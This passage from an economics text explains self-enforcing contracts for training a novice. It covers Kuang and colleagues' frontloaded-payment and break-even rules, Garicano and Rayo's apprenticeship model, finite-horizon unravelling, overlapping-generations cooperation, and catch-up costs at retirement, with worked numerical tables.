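The model has a principal (here a firm), an expert and a novice. The expert has one unit of knowledge and keeps all of it however much he teaches. The novice's knowledge, s, starts at 0, can rise to at most 1 and never falls. The novice makes no decisions.

The firm earns π(s) per period, which rises with the novice's knowledge, s. The expert earns w(s), which falls as s rises because a better novice takes over some of his work. He loses nothing else by teaching. The sum π(s) + w(s) rises with s, so the firm gains more from each lesson than the expert loses. If the parties could make a binding commitment, the expert would teach everything immediately and the firm would compensate him.

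Kuang and colleagues give several settings that produce such payoffs. In one, a firm divides a task between the two workers and pays each a bonus for success because it cannot see their effort. The bonus more than covers the cost of each worker's effort, and the surplus grows with the worker's share of the task. The expert does three-quarters of the task beside an untrained novice and half beside a fully trained one. Fully training the novice cuts the expert's surplus pay by five-ninths and raises the firm's profit by a third. In another setting, the principal is a government that wants a foreign company to share technology with a domestic competitor.

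At the start of period t, the firm sees how much the novice knows, s_t, and makes a payment p_t to the expert. The expert then decides how much to teach. The firm sees the result only at the start of the next period and cannot prove it in court. Limited liability applies, so the firm cannot charge the expert.

In the paper's numerical example, π(s) = s, w(s) = 0.6 − 0.5s² and δ = 0.8. As the novice goes from untrained to fully trained, the expert's earnings per period fall from 0.6 to 0.1, while the firm's rise from 0 to 1.

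### Why the obvious deals fail

The expert will not teach everything now in return for a promise of payment next period, because he foresees that the firm will not pay. Full training would cost him 0.5 in every period from then on, so he needs a payment of 2.5. The firm could easily afford this, since its gain of 1 per period is worth 5. But once the novice knows everything, the expert has nothing left to withhold, and the firm has no reason to pay. Payment in advance fails too, because an expert who expects no further payment will keep the money and teach nothing.

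Spreading the training over several lessons does not help if everyone knows which lesson is the last. Once the expert has given that lesson, the firm has nothing more to buy, so it will not pay for the lesson. Expecting this, the expert will not give it. The lesson before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier lesson. Kuang and colleagues proved that if any training takes place, there must always be another lesson to come, though there may be pauses between lessons. The novice therefore never learns everything by any fixed date.

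### What keeps the firm paying and the expert teaching

After any breach, the firm stops paying and the expert stops teaching. Like the workshops' threat to send shoddy goods forever, this punishment is credible because neither side gains by cooperating alone. No credible punishment is harsher, because the firm can always stop paying and the expert can always stop teaching. The firm would still earn at least π(s_t) per period, since nobody can take the novice's knowledge away, and the expert would earn at least w(s_t).

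Let Π_t be the present value of everything the firm will earn from period t onward if both keep to the contract, after subtracting its payments. The firm makes the payment due in period t if

Π_t ≥ π(s_t)/(1 − δ).

Let W_t be the present value of everything the expert will earn from period t onward, including the payments. When he decides whether to teach in period t, he already has that period's payment, so only later income can motivate him. He teaches if

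W_{t+1} ≥ w(s_t)/(1 − δ).

Now write G(s) for π(s) + w(s), and add the expert's condition for period t − 1 to the firm's condition for period t:

G(s_t) + δG(s_{t+1}) + δ²G(s_{t+2}) + … ≥ [π(s_t) + w(s_{t−1})]/(1 − δ).

This condition is the counterpart of the pooled incentive condition. The left side is what the expert and the firm earn together by continuing, and the right side is the sum of what each could get by stopping. The two stopping payoffs depend on different levels of knowledge because the expert can back out before giving a lesson and the firm can back out after receiving it.

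### Why the firm pays in full at once

In the contract that is best for the firm, the expert's condition holds with equality in every period, so W_t = w(s_{t−1})/(1 − δ) from period 1 onward. The expert's value also consists of this period's earnings and payment plus the discounted value of the rest, so W_t = w(s_t) + p_t + δW_{t+1}. Substituting for W_t and W_{t+1} and solving for the payment gives

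p_t = [w(s_{t−1}) − w(s_t)]/(1 − δ).

The numerator is what the expert loses in each period from now on because of the previous lesson, and dividing it by (1 − δ) gives the present value of those losses. The firm therefore frontloads its payment, covering the expert's entire future loss as soon as it has seen the result of the lesson.

The firm needs to pay the expert upfront for each lesson, because it would default if it compensated him as his losses arose. In the numerical case, the first lesson raises the novice's knowledge to 0.4 and costs the expert 0.08 per period. The firm could pay him 0.4 immediately or 0.08 per period forever, and he would value the two equally. But with instalments, the firm would enter period 2 owing 0.4 in present value for the first lesson and another 0.225 for the second. The second lesson is worth only 0.225 to the firm, and it will only break even on the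 lessons after that, so it would do better to default. With upfront payment, it owes only 0.225 in period 2, which it is willing to pay.

In the investment models described earlier, delayed pay helped because it gave the recipient a reason to stay. Here, delaying pay would increase the payer's debt, giving the payer more reason to default.

The proof that frontloading is best shows how to improve any contract that lacks it. Suppose the expert strictly prefers teaching to stopping in some period.

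1. The parties switch to frontloaded payments for the same lessons. Their joint payoff does not change, but the firm now strictly prefers to make its next payment.
2. They use this slack to make that period's lesson slightly larger, and leave the novice's knowledge at all other dates as planned.
3. The joint payoff rises because the novice learns something sooner. The expert still gets w(0)/(1 − δ) in total, so the firm keeps the gain.
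4. The following lesson is now smaller, so the payment for it is smaller too, and the firm remains willing to make it.

If teaching takes effort, the payment also compensates the expert for that effort. Kuang and colleagues found that the contract keeps the same form as long as a little more teaching is always worth the effort to the two parties, and that training is faster when teaching takes less effort.

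### The break-even rule

In the best contract, the firm's condition also holds with equality from period 1 onward, so the combined condition does too. Comparing it in two neighbouring periods removes the infinite sum and leaves the break-even rule:

δ[π(s_{t+1}) − π(s_t)] = w(s_{t−1}) − w(s_t).

The right side is the expert's loss per period from the previous lesson, which the firm must now compensate. The left side is the firm's gain per period from the next lesson, discounted because it begins one period later. The firm pays for the previous lesson only to get the next one, which is worth exactly what it pays.

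The table applies the rule to the numerical case.

| Period | Novice's knowledge | Expert's earnings before payment | Payment | Value to the firm of this period's lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.445 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.424 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Long run | 0.8 | 0.28 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

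Progress becomes very slow. The novice's knowledge is about 0.69 after ten lessons and about 0.785 after a hundred, still short of 0.8.

The firm pays nothing in period 0, because the expert would keep a payment made before any teaching whatever he did, so it would not motivate him. Kuang and colleagues therefore describe the first training as free, which is slightly misleading because the payment of 0.4 in period 1 fully compensates the expert for the first lesson. That lesson is free only in the sense that the firm breaks even on everything after it. The firm's whole profit is thus the value of the first lesson, 1.6, and the best contract is the one with the largest first lesson that the parties can sustain.

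### How large the first lesson can be

Rearranging the break-even rule shows that δπ(s_{t+1}) + w(s_t) has the same value in every period. That value is δπ(s_1) + w(0) in period 0 and δπ(s̄) + w(s̄) in the long run, when the novice's knowledge settles at some level s̄. The first lesson is therefore largest when s̄ maximises δπ(s) + w(s).

In the numerical case, the expression to maximise is 0.8s + 0.6 − 0.5s². It peaks at s = 0.8, where it equals 0.92. Setting 0.8s_1 + 0.6 equal to 0.92 gives s_1 = 0.4, and each later level follows from

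s_{t+1} = 0.4 + 0.625s_t².

If the firm asked for a first lesson of 0.45 instead, it would owe the expert more in period 1 and would need a larger second lesson to make that payment worthwhile. That lesson would require a larger payment and a larger third lesson. By the tenth lesson, the novice's knowledge would have to reach 1.06, which is more than the expert has. The firm would refuse to pay for the ninth lesson, so the expert would not give it, and the whole plan would fail.

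Kuang and colleagues proved that no other self-enforcing schedule puts the novice further ahead at any date. All efficient contracts between the firm and the expert therefore have the same lessons and later payments, and differ only in the initial payment. In the numerical case, this payment can be anything from 0 to 1.6. At 0, the firm gets the whole gain from the training, and the expert is as well off as if he had never taught. At 1.6, the expert gets the whole gain. Bargaining power affects how the two split the gain, but not the speed of the training.

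With a binding commitment, immediate full training would raise the parties' joint payoff by 2 in present value. The relational contract raises it by 1.6, or 80 per cent of that.

### A contract with no margin for error

Ending the training forever hurts both sides, so after a breach they would be tempted to start again. Restarting need not weaken the agreement if the defaulter does not profit from it, as in Levin's answer to renegotiation. If the firm withholds the 0.4 in period 1, the expert can skip that period's lesson and resume once the firm has paid what it owes. The firm only breaks even on the lessons it pays for, so resuming on these terms is worth no more to it than stopping for good. If the expert skips a lesson, the firm can pay nothing more until he has given it.

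The same calculation shows that a small piece of bad news can end the agreement, because the firm is always indifferent between paying and stopping. Suppose δ falls to 0.75 after the first lesson because the product line has become more likely to close. The expert's loss is now worth 0.32, but the planned second lesson is worth only 0.3 to the firm. No other schedule makes up the difference, because the largest second lesson the parties could now sustain is smaller than the planned one. The firm therefore does not pay, and the expert has trained a rival without compensation. Parties who expect such shocks would be wise to begin with a smaller lesson than the model recommends.

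### When no training is possible

Now let the expert's earnings be w(s) = 0.6 − 0.6s and let δ be 0.5, with π(s) = s as before. Full training would still raise joint earnings, from 0.6 to 1 per period. But δπ(s) + w(s) is 0.6 − 0.1s, which is highest at s = 0, so the best self-enforcing contract has no training.

The break-even rule explains why. A lesson of 0.1 costs the expert 0.06 per period. To make it worth paying for, the next lesson must raise the firm's earnings by 0.12, because the gain arrives a period later and δ is 0.5. Each lesson must therefore be 20 per cent larger than the one before. Even if the expert begins with a lesson of 0.01, he will not have enough knowledge left for the seventeenth.

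If δ were 0.8, each lesson could be 25 per cent smaller than the last. The expert could begin with a lesson of 0.25, and the novice would eventually learn everything. The turning point is a δ of 0.6, where the lessons stay the same size.

Kuang and colleagues proved that there are in general two patience thresholds. Below the lower one, no training is possible. Above the upper one, the novice's knowledge approaches 1. Between them, it approaches a limit below 1, and the expert never teaches the rest. This middle range exists when later knowledge costs the expert more than earlier knowledge. For example, if π(s) = s and w(s) = 0.6 − 0.3s − 0.25s², the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.8.

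| Discount factor δ | Knowledge after the first lesson | After the second lesson | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 1 |

The thresholds can also lie at the extremes or coincide. In the paper's numerical case, they are 0 and 1 and the novice's long-run knowledge equals δ, so training is always possible but never complete. In the divided-task example, there is a single threshold below 0.42, and any firm more patient than that threshold can eventually have its novice fully trained.

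The last row of the table shows that training stays gradual even as δ approaches 1. No matter how patient the firm is, it will pay for past lessons only if the expert still has something to teach.

Patient parties may lose little from gradual training, though. In the paper's numerical case, the share of the possible gain that the contract achieves happens to equal δ, so it is 99 per cent when δ is 0.99. The result also concerns the number of lessons, not years. A δ close to 1 may mean that the periods are short, as when the firm tests the novice every week instead of every year, and the same number of lessons then takes much less time.

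### Apprentices who pay with their work

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, reached nearly opposite conclusions about patience and the length of training. In their model, the expert profits directly from the novice instead of being paid to teach. The novice has no money, so he works in exchange for knowledge, and he can leave at any time and use what he has learned elsewhere. The best agreement for the expert follows what they call the 1/e rule, where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The expert first gives the novice enough free training to produce 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of what a fully trained worker would. The novice then earns the remaining knowledge by working, finishes learning in a finite time, and from then on keeps what he produces.

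The working-paper version of *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) shows where this number comes from. Suppose a fully trained novice produces 1 per period, and training continues for n periods after the first lesson. A novice who stays hands over everything he produces until training ends and then earns 1 per period, while one who leaves after the first lesson earns his current output forever. He stays only if that output is no more than δⁿ. His output can then grow at the rate of interest until it reaches 1.

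The expert collects n payments, each with a present value of δⁿ, for a total of nδⁿ. Longer training means more payments, but each is worth less. The total is largest when n is about 1/|ln δ|, where δⁿ is about 1/e. The table gives the best whole number of periods and the present value of the output lost because the expert does not teach everything at once.

| Discount factor δ | Periods of training after the first lesson | Output after the first lesson | Output lost to delay |
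|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| 0.85 | 6 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.37 | 9.1 |

In Garicano and Rayo's model, a patient novice will wait longer for the same reward, and the expert exploits this by teaching more slowly. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the loss settles at about 26 per cent of everything the novice could have produced. In Kuang and colleagues' model, patience speeds up training because it makes future lessons more valuable to the firm, which pays more for them. The results differ because the expert gains an extra period of free labour by slowing down, while the firm always wants the novice trained sooner.

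At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the formula implies about 20 years of unpaid work, which is hard to believe. If there is also a 10 per cent chance each year that the relationship ends for other reasons, the figure falls to six or seven years. Garicano and Rayo point to junior lawyers and consultants who spend years on routine work while "paying their dues". They call the evidence from law firms anecdotal, and these firms might train slowly for other reasons, such as the time it takes to learn the job.

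*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) extends the model to AI that can do the menial work novices exchange for training. The outcome depends on the ratio of what a graduate produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is lower, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, training becomes shorter, and apprenticeships may collapse. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo described this as "a race between the two" effects of AI.

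### Why one kind of training ends and the other does not

Rivalry between expert and novice does not by itself explain why training never ends in Kuang and colleagues' model. Garicano and Rayo also considered a novice who competes with the expert, and found that rivalry slows the training but that it still ends. Suppose each unit the novice produces reduces the expert's own output by half a unit. At δ = 0.85, Garicano and Rayo's formula then gives 13 periods of training after the first lesson instead of 6, and the novice starts at 12 per cent of full output instead of 38 per cent.

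The two models differ more fundamentally in how the parties exchange knowledge for payment. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the expert and novice can swap a lesson for a payment on the spot, so the novice can pay for the last lesson as he receives it and neither side has to trust the other afterwards. Kuang and colleagues point out that the expert would never teach the last of his knowledge if he could instead decide how much to teach after the novice had worked.

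Money plays a different role in the two models for the same reason. In Garicano and Rayo's model, a novice who could afford the full value of the training would buy all of it on the first day. Kuang and colleagues' firm has all the money it needs, but it cannot buy the training all at once because it pays before each lesson and sees the result only afterwards. The expert must always have something left to teach as long as the firm pays before seeing results and the only penalty for default is the loss of future dealings.

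## Cooperation among people who retire

In Kuang and colleagues' baseline model, the expert never retires, so there is always another lesson to come. Real people do retire, often on a date known years ahead, and a known last period can destroy a relational contract even when it is far away.

If the buyer and supplier of components knew that they would deal for only ten periods, their agreement would fail from the last period backwards, just as the workshops' cooperation does when they know which month is the last. Economists call this unravelling. The pooled incentive condition counts only surplus that the parties expect to earn, and here they expect none. The threat of losing future surplus therefore can't deter the buyer from withholding the bonus of 4 in period 7, even though, with δ at 0.9, a surplus of 3 in each of the three remaining periods would be worth 7.3 at that point.

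Cooperation can unravel even in an endless relationship, where the argument has no last period to start from. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) shows this with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5. Their discount factor starts close to 1 and falls towards 0.5, as it might if the relationship became less likely to survive each year. In the distant future, continued cooperation will be worth little more than 2, less than the 3 that a player gains by defecting. Cooperation must therefore fail eventually, and so it fails from the start. If a lone defector earns 4 instead, the gain is only 2, and the players can cooperate forever.

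### When the last period can go more than one way

Unravelling also requires that the parties' conduct in the last period be fixed in advance. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1985) studied games in which it is not. If the last period has several equilibria and a player prefers some to others, the parties can reward or punish that player's earlier conduct by which equilibrium they play.

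In *Hybrid Contracting in Repeated Interactions*, Ganglmair, Klix and Shin (2025) use a simple game of this kind to describe an alliance between two firms. Each firm can work, loaf or shirk. The table gives one firm's payoffs for values that fit their assumptions, and the same table applies to the other firm.

| | The other works | The other loafs | The other shirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | −0.2 | −2 |
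| Loaf | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Shirk | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

In a single period, it is an equilibrium for both firms to loaf, and also for both to shirk. The firms can therefore agree to work until the last period and then loaf, but to shirk for the rest of the alliance if either fails to work before then. A firm that shirks in the second-last period gains 0.3 immediately and loses 0.6 in the last period, so it prefers to work if δ is at least 0.5. Cheating earlier is less tempting because the punishment lasts longer.

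If one final period is too short to deter cheating, the parties can set aside several. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains that the number needed does not depend on the length of the whole game, so in a long enough game these periods hardly affect the average payoff. Patient players can then come close to any outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless game.

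Cooperation is possible even if only one player cares how the game ends, provided that player can be used to influence the others. In one of Smith's examples, players 1 and 2 earn 2 in every one-shot equilibrium, while player 3 earns 2 in some and 3 in others. The prospect of earning 3 at the end can induce player 3 to accept a lower payoff just before. Player 3's action changes what player 2 can earn, so it can reward or punish player 2, and players 2 and 3 can then influence player 1. Without discounting, player 2's equilibrium payoff can vary only if the game lasts at least 5 periods, and player 1's only if it lasts at least 19. If no such chain of incentives reaches a player, that player earns the one-shot payoff in every equilibrium, however long the game.

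The objection about starting afresh applies to these endings too. After a breach, both firms in the alliance would rather loaf than shirk in the last period. If they always agree to loaf, the last period no longer depends on earlier conduct and the alliance unravels. Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that as the game gets longer, the set of payoffs that survive renegotiation shrinks to a single point or to a connected set of efficient outcomes. The players do better when they disagree about which ending is best, because the victim of a breach can then insist on the ending the offender dislikes.

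### Contracts and deposits for the last period

Ganglmair and colleagues studied firms that begin an alliance informally but agree at the outset on a contract that binds them only near the end. The researchers call such a contract a smooth landing. The table compares several contracts for the alliance described above.

| What the contract requires | Lowest δ | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | Work, then loaf in the last period |
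| Work in the last period | 0.5 | Work, loaf in the second-last period, then work |
| No shirking in the last period | 0.75 | Work throughout |
| In the last period, work if both have always worked, otherwise shirk | 0.3 | Work throughout |
| Work in every period | Any | Work throughout |

A contract that requires work in the last period doesn't fix the problem. Since the firms will work in that period whatever happened before, they can no longer use it to reward or punish anyone, and the problem moves one period earlier. Under a ban on shirking, both firms working and both firms loafing are equilibria, so they can work if nobody has cheated and loaf if somebody has. A firm that cheats now loses 0.4 in the last period instead of 0.6, so the firms must be more patient under this contract than with no contract.

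A smooth landing has a cost advantage over a contract for the whole alliance. Ganglmair and colleagues assume that the firms pay a fixed enforcement cost when the contract first takes effect. In an alliance of 11 periods with δ at 0.8, a smooth landing is worthwhile if that cost is below 0.4. A contract that covers every period is worthwhile only if the cost is below about 0.04, because the firms pay it at the start and the contract improves only the last period.

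The model assumes that a court can tell work from loafing and shirking, which rules out many of the relationships that need relational contracts. The version that works at a δ of 0.3 is especially hard to believe, because a court would have to establish how both firms had behaved throughout the alliance and then, after a breach, order both of them to shirk, even though both would gladly agree to ignore the order.

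Money avoids this difficulty because it can go to the victim. In the 1998 article, Benoît and Krishna consider two players in a prisoner's dilemma who open a joint bank account at the start, which holds 8 by the end. Each player then proposes a division, and they get the money only if their proposals match. If both have cooperated, they take 4 each, and if one has defected in the last period, the other takes everything. A defector gains 3 but loses 4, and the victim has no reason to forgive. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, each player has to deposit only about 0.54 for the account to reach 8 after 41 years.

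Benoît and Krishna suggest that the traditional retirement gift of a gold watch, though worth little compared with a lifetime's wages, could also be enough to keep an employee honest in the final weeks. The employer must be willing to hand it over, which is easier to believe if younger employees are watching.

### Replacing members one at a time

Those younger employees can also help sustain cooperation. In an overlapping-generations game, each person is active for a limited time, but newcomers arrive before the old leave, so the organisation has no last period even though every member does. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) uses such games to explain why people with finite careers cooperate more in a lasting organisation than a one-period model would predict. Salant (1991) also studied games of this kind.

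Suppose an organisation has four members, each of whom serves for four periods. In every period the oldest retires and a newcomer replaces them. A member who works loses 1 from their payoff but adds 0.5 to every member's payoff, including their own. Working therefore leaves that member 0.5 worse off, so nobody would work if there were only one period.

Suppose everyone works except the oldest member, and any other shirking ends cooperation for good. Three members work, so everyone receives 1.5. Those who work each net 0.5 after subtracting 1 for effort, and the oldest keeps the full 1.5. If cooperation ends, everyone earns nothing.

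| Period of service | Gain from shirking now | Future loss from shirking | Lowest δ at which the member works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5δ + 0.5δ² + 1.5δ³ | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5δ + 1.5δ² | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5δ | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | None | Never works |

The arrangement holds if δ is at least about 0.47. If all four retired together, they could not cooperate at any δ. The threat to stop working is credible because a member who works alone loses 0.5 and does not revive cooperation.

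The newest member is the hardest to motivate, although they have the longest future in the organisation. Most of the reward for working is the easy final period, which is three periods away for a newcomer. When members are more patient, with δ above 2/3, the newest member instead has the most to lose. At a δ of 0.9, a newcomer who shirks would lose 1.95 in future benefits, while a member in the third period would lose only 1.35. The organisation could then ask more of newcomers than of anyone else, which fits Cremer's finding that it can be best to give the youngest workers the most arduous tasks.

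Four members who lived forever could all work in every period, which would raise the joint payoff from 3 to 4 and require a δ of only 1/3. With retirement, the organisation must either expect no work from members in their last period or give them duties that are no burden. An expert whose last duty is to train a successor fits neither case. Always excusing the two oldest members would lower the joint payoff to 2 and raise the required δ to about 0.57, because members would earn nothing until they stopped working.

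Longer careers reduce the loss. If each member served for eight periods and the organisation replaced one every second period, only half the periods would have an idle member. The joint payoff would average 3.5, and a δ of about 0.43 would be enough. With a replacement every tenth period, the average would be 3.9.

Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that if lives and overlaps are long enough, the players can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome, even if the one-period game has only one equilibrium. Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, obtained similar results. In Benoît and Krishna's version of the proof, each player is rewarded near the end of life with a stretch in which the others do whatever suits that player best, and anyone who misbehaves loses this reward.

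Kandori also used retirement to solve a problem with punishment. People who harm themselves by punishing an offender need a reward afterwards, and in some games anything that rewards them also rewards the offender. In an organisation whose members retire, the punishers can be rewarded after the offender has left. However, Xu and Potters (2018), in *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, found at best weak laboratory support for the idea that overlapping membership promotes cooperation.

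### Favours between people of different ages

Overlapping lives also change the payoffs members could get if enforcement were no problem. Suppose two people share an office with one good desk, which is worth 1 per period to whoever has it. If both stay forever and share the desk equally, each averages 0.5. Now suppose each person serves two equally long stretches, first as junior and then as senior, and the junior always gets the desk. If a benefit in the second stretch is worth half as much as one in the first, each person's discounted average rises to 1/1.5, or about 0.67, because they have the desk when they value it most.

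Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, worked out the full range of such payoffs when every generation follows the same plan. The range depends only on the payoffs of the one-period game and on δ^T, where T is the number of periods between one retirement and the next. It shrinks as δ rises, because patient people care less about when they have the desk and so have less to trade. This is unusual in repeated games, where more patience normally allows more payoffs.

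A payoff that is feasible in this sense need not be self-enforcing. Giving the desk to juniors leaves seniors with little to look forward to, whereas the four-member organisation relied on a reward at the end. According to Kim and Morooka, Morooka proved in 2021 that, once δ is fixed, players can sustain even these additional payoffs if the overlaps are long enough, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

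### What newcomers know about the past

People who have always been present remember every breach, but a newcomer has to learn about earlier ones from somebody else. In the four-member organisation, newcomers only need to see what happened in the period before they joined. After a breach everyone shirks, so each newcomer sees shirking and shirks too.

If newcomers could not see past behavior, cooperation would be much harder to sustain. Each newcomer would work in their first period, not knowing that cooperation had ended, and everyone else would benefit. A member who shirked in their first period would then earn 0.5 in each of the next two periods, the same as by cooperating, and would lose only 1 in the last. Such a small and distant loss deters shirking only if δ is at least 0.79.

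Some arrangements fail even when newcomers see the recent past. *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (Bhaskar 1998) studies a pension scheme without a government, in which the young support the old and expect the next generation to support them in turn. If each young person sees only whether the previous one paid, one possible rule is to pay if that person did and to punish a default by not paying. But someone who sees a default can still qualify for support by paying, because the next generation does not see the earlier default. The young therefore pay regardless of what their predecessors did, and defaults go unpunished. A better rule would excuse people who withheld payment only to punish a default, but to apply it the young would have to know what their predecessors saw, and so on back through the generations.

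A young person can restart the pension scheme alone, but in the four-member organisation, a member who works while the other three shirk does not restart cooperation.

Bhaskar found that the scheme can survive if people randomise. A person who is indifferent between paying and not paying is willing to base the choice on how their predecessor behaved. But if people's preferences also vary slightly for private reasons, almost nobody is exactly indifferent, and the scheme collapses because people choose according to these small differences rather than their predecessor's conduct.

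Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, extended the result to any game in which one player moves at a time and all players but one are short-lived and see only the recent past. The only equilibria that survive small private variations in payoffs are those in which players ignore past events that no longer affect their payoffs. In their chain-store game, each rival sees only what happened to the one before, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. The result does not cover games in which players act at the same time, because two players can then each respond to the past only because the other does. Limited information can prevent cooperation in such games too. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, proved that it does in certain classes of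 games when new entrants see only recent history.

People may also tamper with the record. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) was motivated partly by restaurants that bribe customers to remove bad reviews. In the model, members of two large populations meet new partners every period. They see a partner's record but not how long the partner has been active, and they can delete the evidence of any of their own actions. A member who cheats and deletes the evidence is no worse off than before, so the threat of a bad record does not deter cheating. Only the prospect of a better record can motivate cooperation, and members stop cooperating once improving their record would no longer benefit them.

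Pei found that cooperation can survive at intermediate lifespans if members give up less by cooperating with a partner who defects than with one who cooperates. Juniors, who have never cooperated, cooperate when they meet seniors, who have cooperated at least once and now defect against everyone. The seniors resemble the idle oldest member of the four-member organisation, but nobody makes them retire on schedule. If members stay active for a very long time, there are so many seniors that they mostly meet one another. Becoming a senior is then no longer worth the effort, and cooperation almost disappears.

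In most repeated games, impatience and a high risk of leaving have the same effect because both lower δ. Their effects differ here because the risk of leaving also determines how many seniors there are. Members can sustain cooperation only if enough of them leave, however patient they are.

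## The catch-up cost as a punishment in contracts with successive experts

Retirement creates a last lesson, and in the baseline model a known last lesson rules out all the earlier ones. Kuang and colleagues found that training survives retirement if an undertrained successor costs the firm something, which they call the catch-up cost, C. The firm never pays C under the best contract, but without it the firm could not get any useful training.

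### The retirement model

Each worker has a career of 2K periods, the first K as a novice and the last K as an expert. When the expert retires, the novice takes his place and a new novice who knows nothing arrives, so the firm always employs one of each. As before, the firm earns π(s) per period and the expert earns w(s), where s is the current novice's knowledge.

An expert needs full knowledge to do the job. If a novice finishes his K periods with knowledge s below 1, the firm must spend C(s) to make up the difference. This might mean an outside course, a hired specialist or months of supervised practice. The cost falls as s rises and is zero when s is 1.

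The order of moves is the same as in the baseline, so an expert has already left when the firm sees the result of his last lesson.

Kuang and colleagues look for the stationary contract that is best for the firm, where "stationary" means that every expert gets the same schedule of lessons and payments. They assume that an expert's teaching does not depend on how well his predecessor taught him. They can then analyse each expert's tenure as a separate game of K periods, numbered 0 to K − 1. After a breach, all payments and training stop until the next expert takes over.

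### What the last lesson is worth

Suppose first that the catch-up cost C is zero. In the expert's last period, another lesson is worth nothing to the firm because the firm can qualify the novice for free, so it pays nothing. One period earlier, the expert foresees this, and a lesson would still reduce his earnings in his last period, so he does not teach. The firm then has no reason to pay in that earlier period either, and the contract unravels. Only the last lesson can take place, because it does not harm the expert, but it is useless to the firm.

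A positive catch-up cost gives the firm a reason to want the last lesson. If the firm does not pay what it owes, the retiring expert can refuse to teach, and the firm must then qualify the novice itself. So the firm will pay for the second-last lesson to get the last one. The expert is then willing to give the second-last lesson, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier lesson.

The retiring expert is willing to complete the training because the novice can no longer take any of his work. The Chinese proverb that opens Kuang and colleagues' paper, "Teach an apprentice, and the master may starve", no longer applies to him. In the best contract, the novice therefore knows everything by the time the expert leaves. Any shortfall would cost the firm money without benefiting the expert.

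### The payment and break-even rules

Let A_t be the value in period t of receiving 1 in every period until the expert retires:

A_t = 1 + δ + … + δ^(K−1−t).

If the firm defaults in period t, the novice's knowledge stays at s_t for the rest of the expert's tenure, and the firm pays C(s_t) at the end. The firm therefore honours its payment if

Π_t ≥ A_t π(s_t) − δ^(K−1−t) C(s_t),

where Π_t is what the firm earns over the rest of the tenure by keeping to the contract. (The paper prints s_k instead of s_t in the last term, but its later formulas require s_t.) The expert's condition is the same as in the baseline, except that he counts his earnings only until retirement.

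In the best contract, the firm pays nothing in period 0. From period 1 onward, its payment is

p_t = A_t [w(s_{t−1}) − w(s_t)].

The payment is still frontloaded, but it covers the expert's losses only until he retires. The closer he is to retirement, the smaller those losses are, so the firm pays less for the same lesson.

The break-even rule gains a term for the catch-up cost:

(A_t − 1)[π(s_{t+1}) − π(s_t)] + δ^(K−1−t)[C(s_t) − C(s_{t+1})] = A_t [w(s_{t−1}) − w(s_t)].

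The left side is what the next lesson is worth to the firm. The lesson raises the firm's earnings until the expert retires and reduces the catch-up cost the firm would face then. The right side is the payment for the previous lesson. In the last period, A_t − 1 is zero, so only the saving in the catch-up cost remains on the left side.

The next table applies these rules to the numerical case used for the long-lived expert, in which π(s) = s, w(s) = 0.6 − 0.5s² and δ = 0.8. Each expert serves five periods, and the catch-up cost is C(s) = c(1 − s), so c is the cost of qualifying a novice who knows nothing.

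| Start of period | Knowledge if c = 0.1 | Payment if c = 0.1 | Knowledge if c = 1 | Knowledge if the expert never retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 5 (expert has retired) | 1 | | 1 | 0.62 |

When c is 0.1, the expert teaches a lot at the beginning, little in the middle and a lot at the end. He saves about 40 per cent of his knowledge for his last period because he needs something to withhold if the firm does not pay.

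The catch-up cost has little direct effect on the early payments. When the firm pays 0.20 in period 1, about 97 per cent of what it expects in return is higher earnings from the next lesson, and only 3 per cent is a lower catch-up cost. But the firm can expect the next lesson only because the expert can expect the next payment, and the last payment in this chain is 0.04, which the firm makes only to avoid the catch-up cost. Discounted to the start of the tenure, that payment is worth 0.016, and the training it makes possible raises the joint earnings of the firm and the expert by 0.84.

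### Two periods as an expert

The mechanism is easiest to see when K is 2. The expert gives one lesson in period 0, the firm pays him in period 1, and he then teaches the rest. The break-even rule reduces to

C(s_1) = w(0) − w(s_1).

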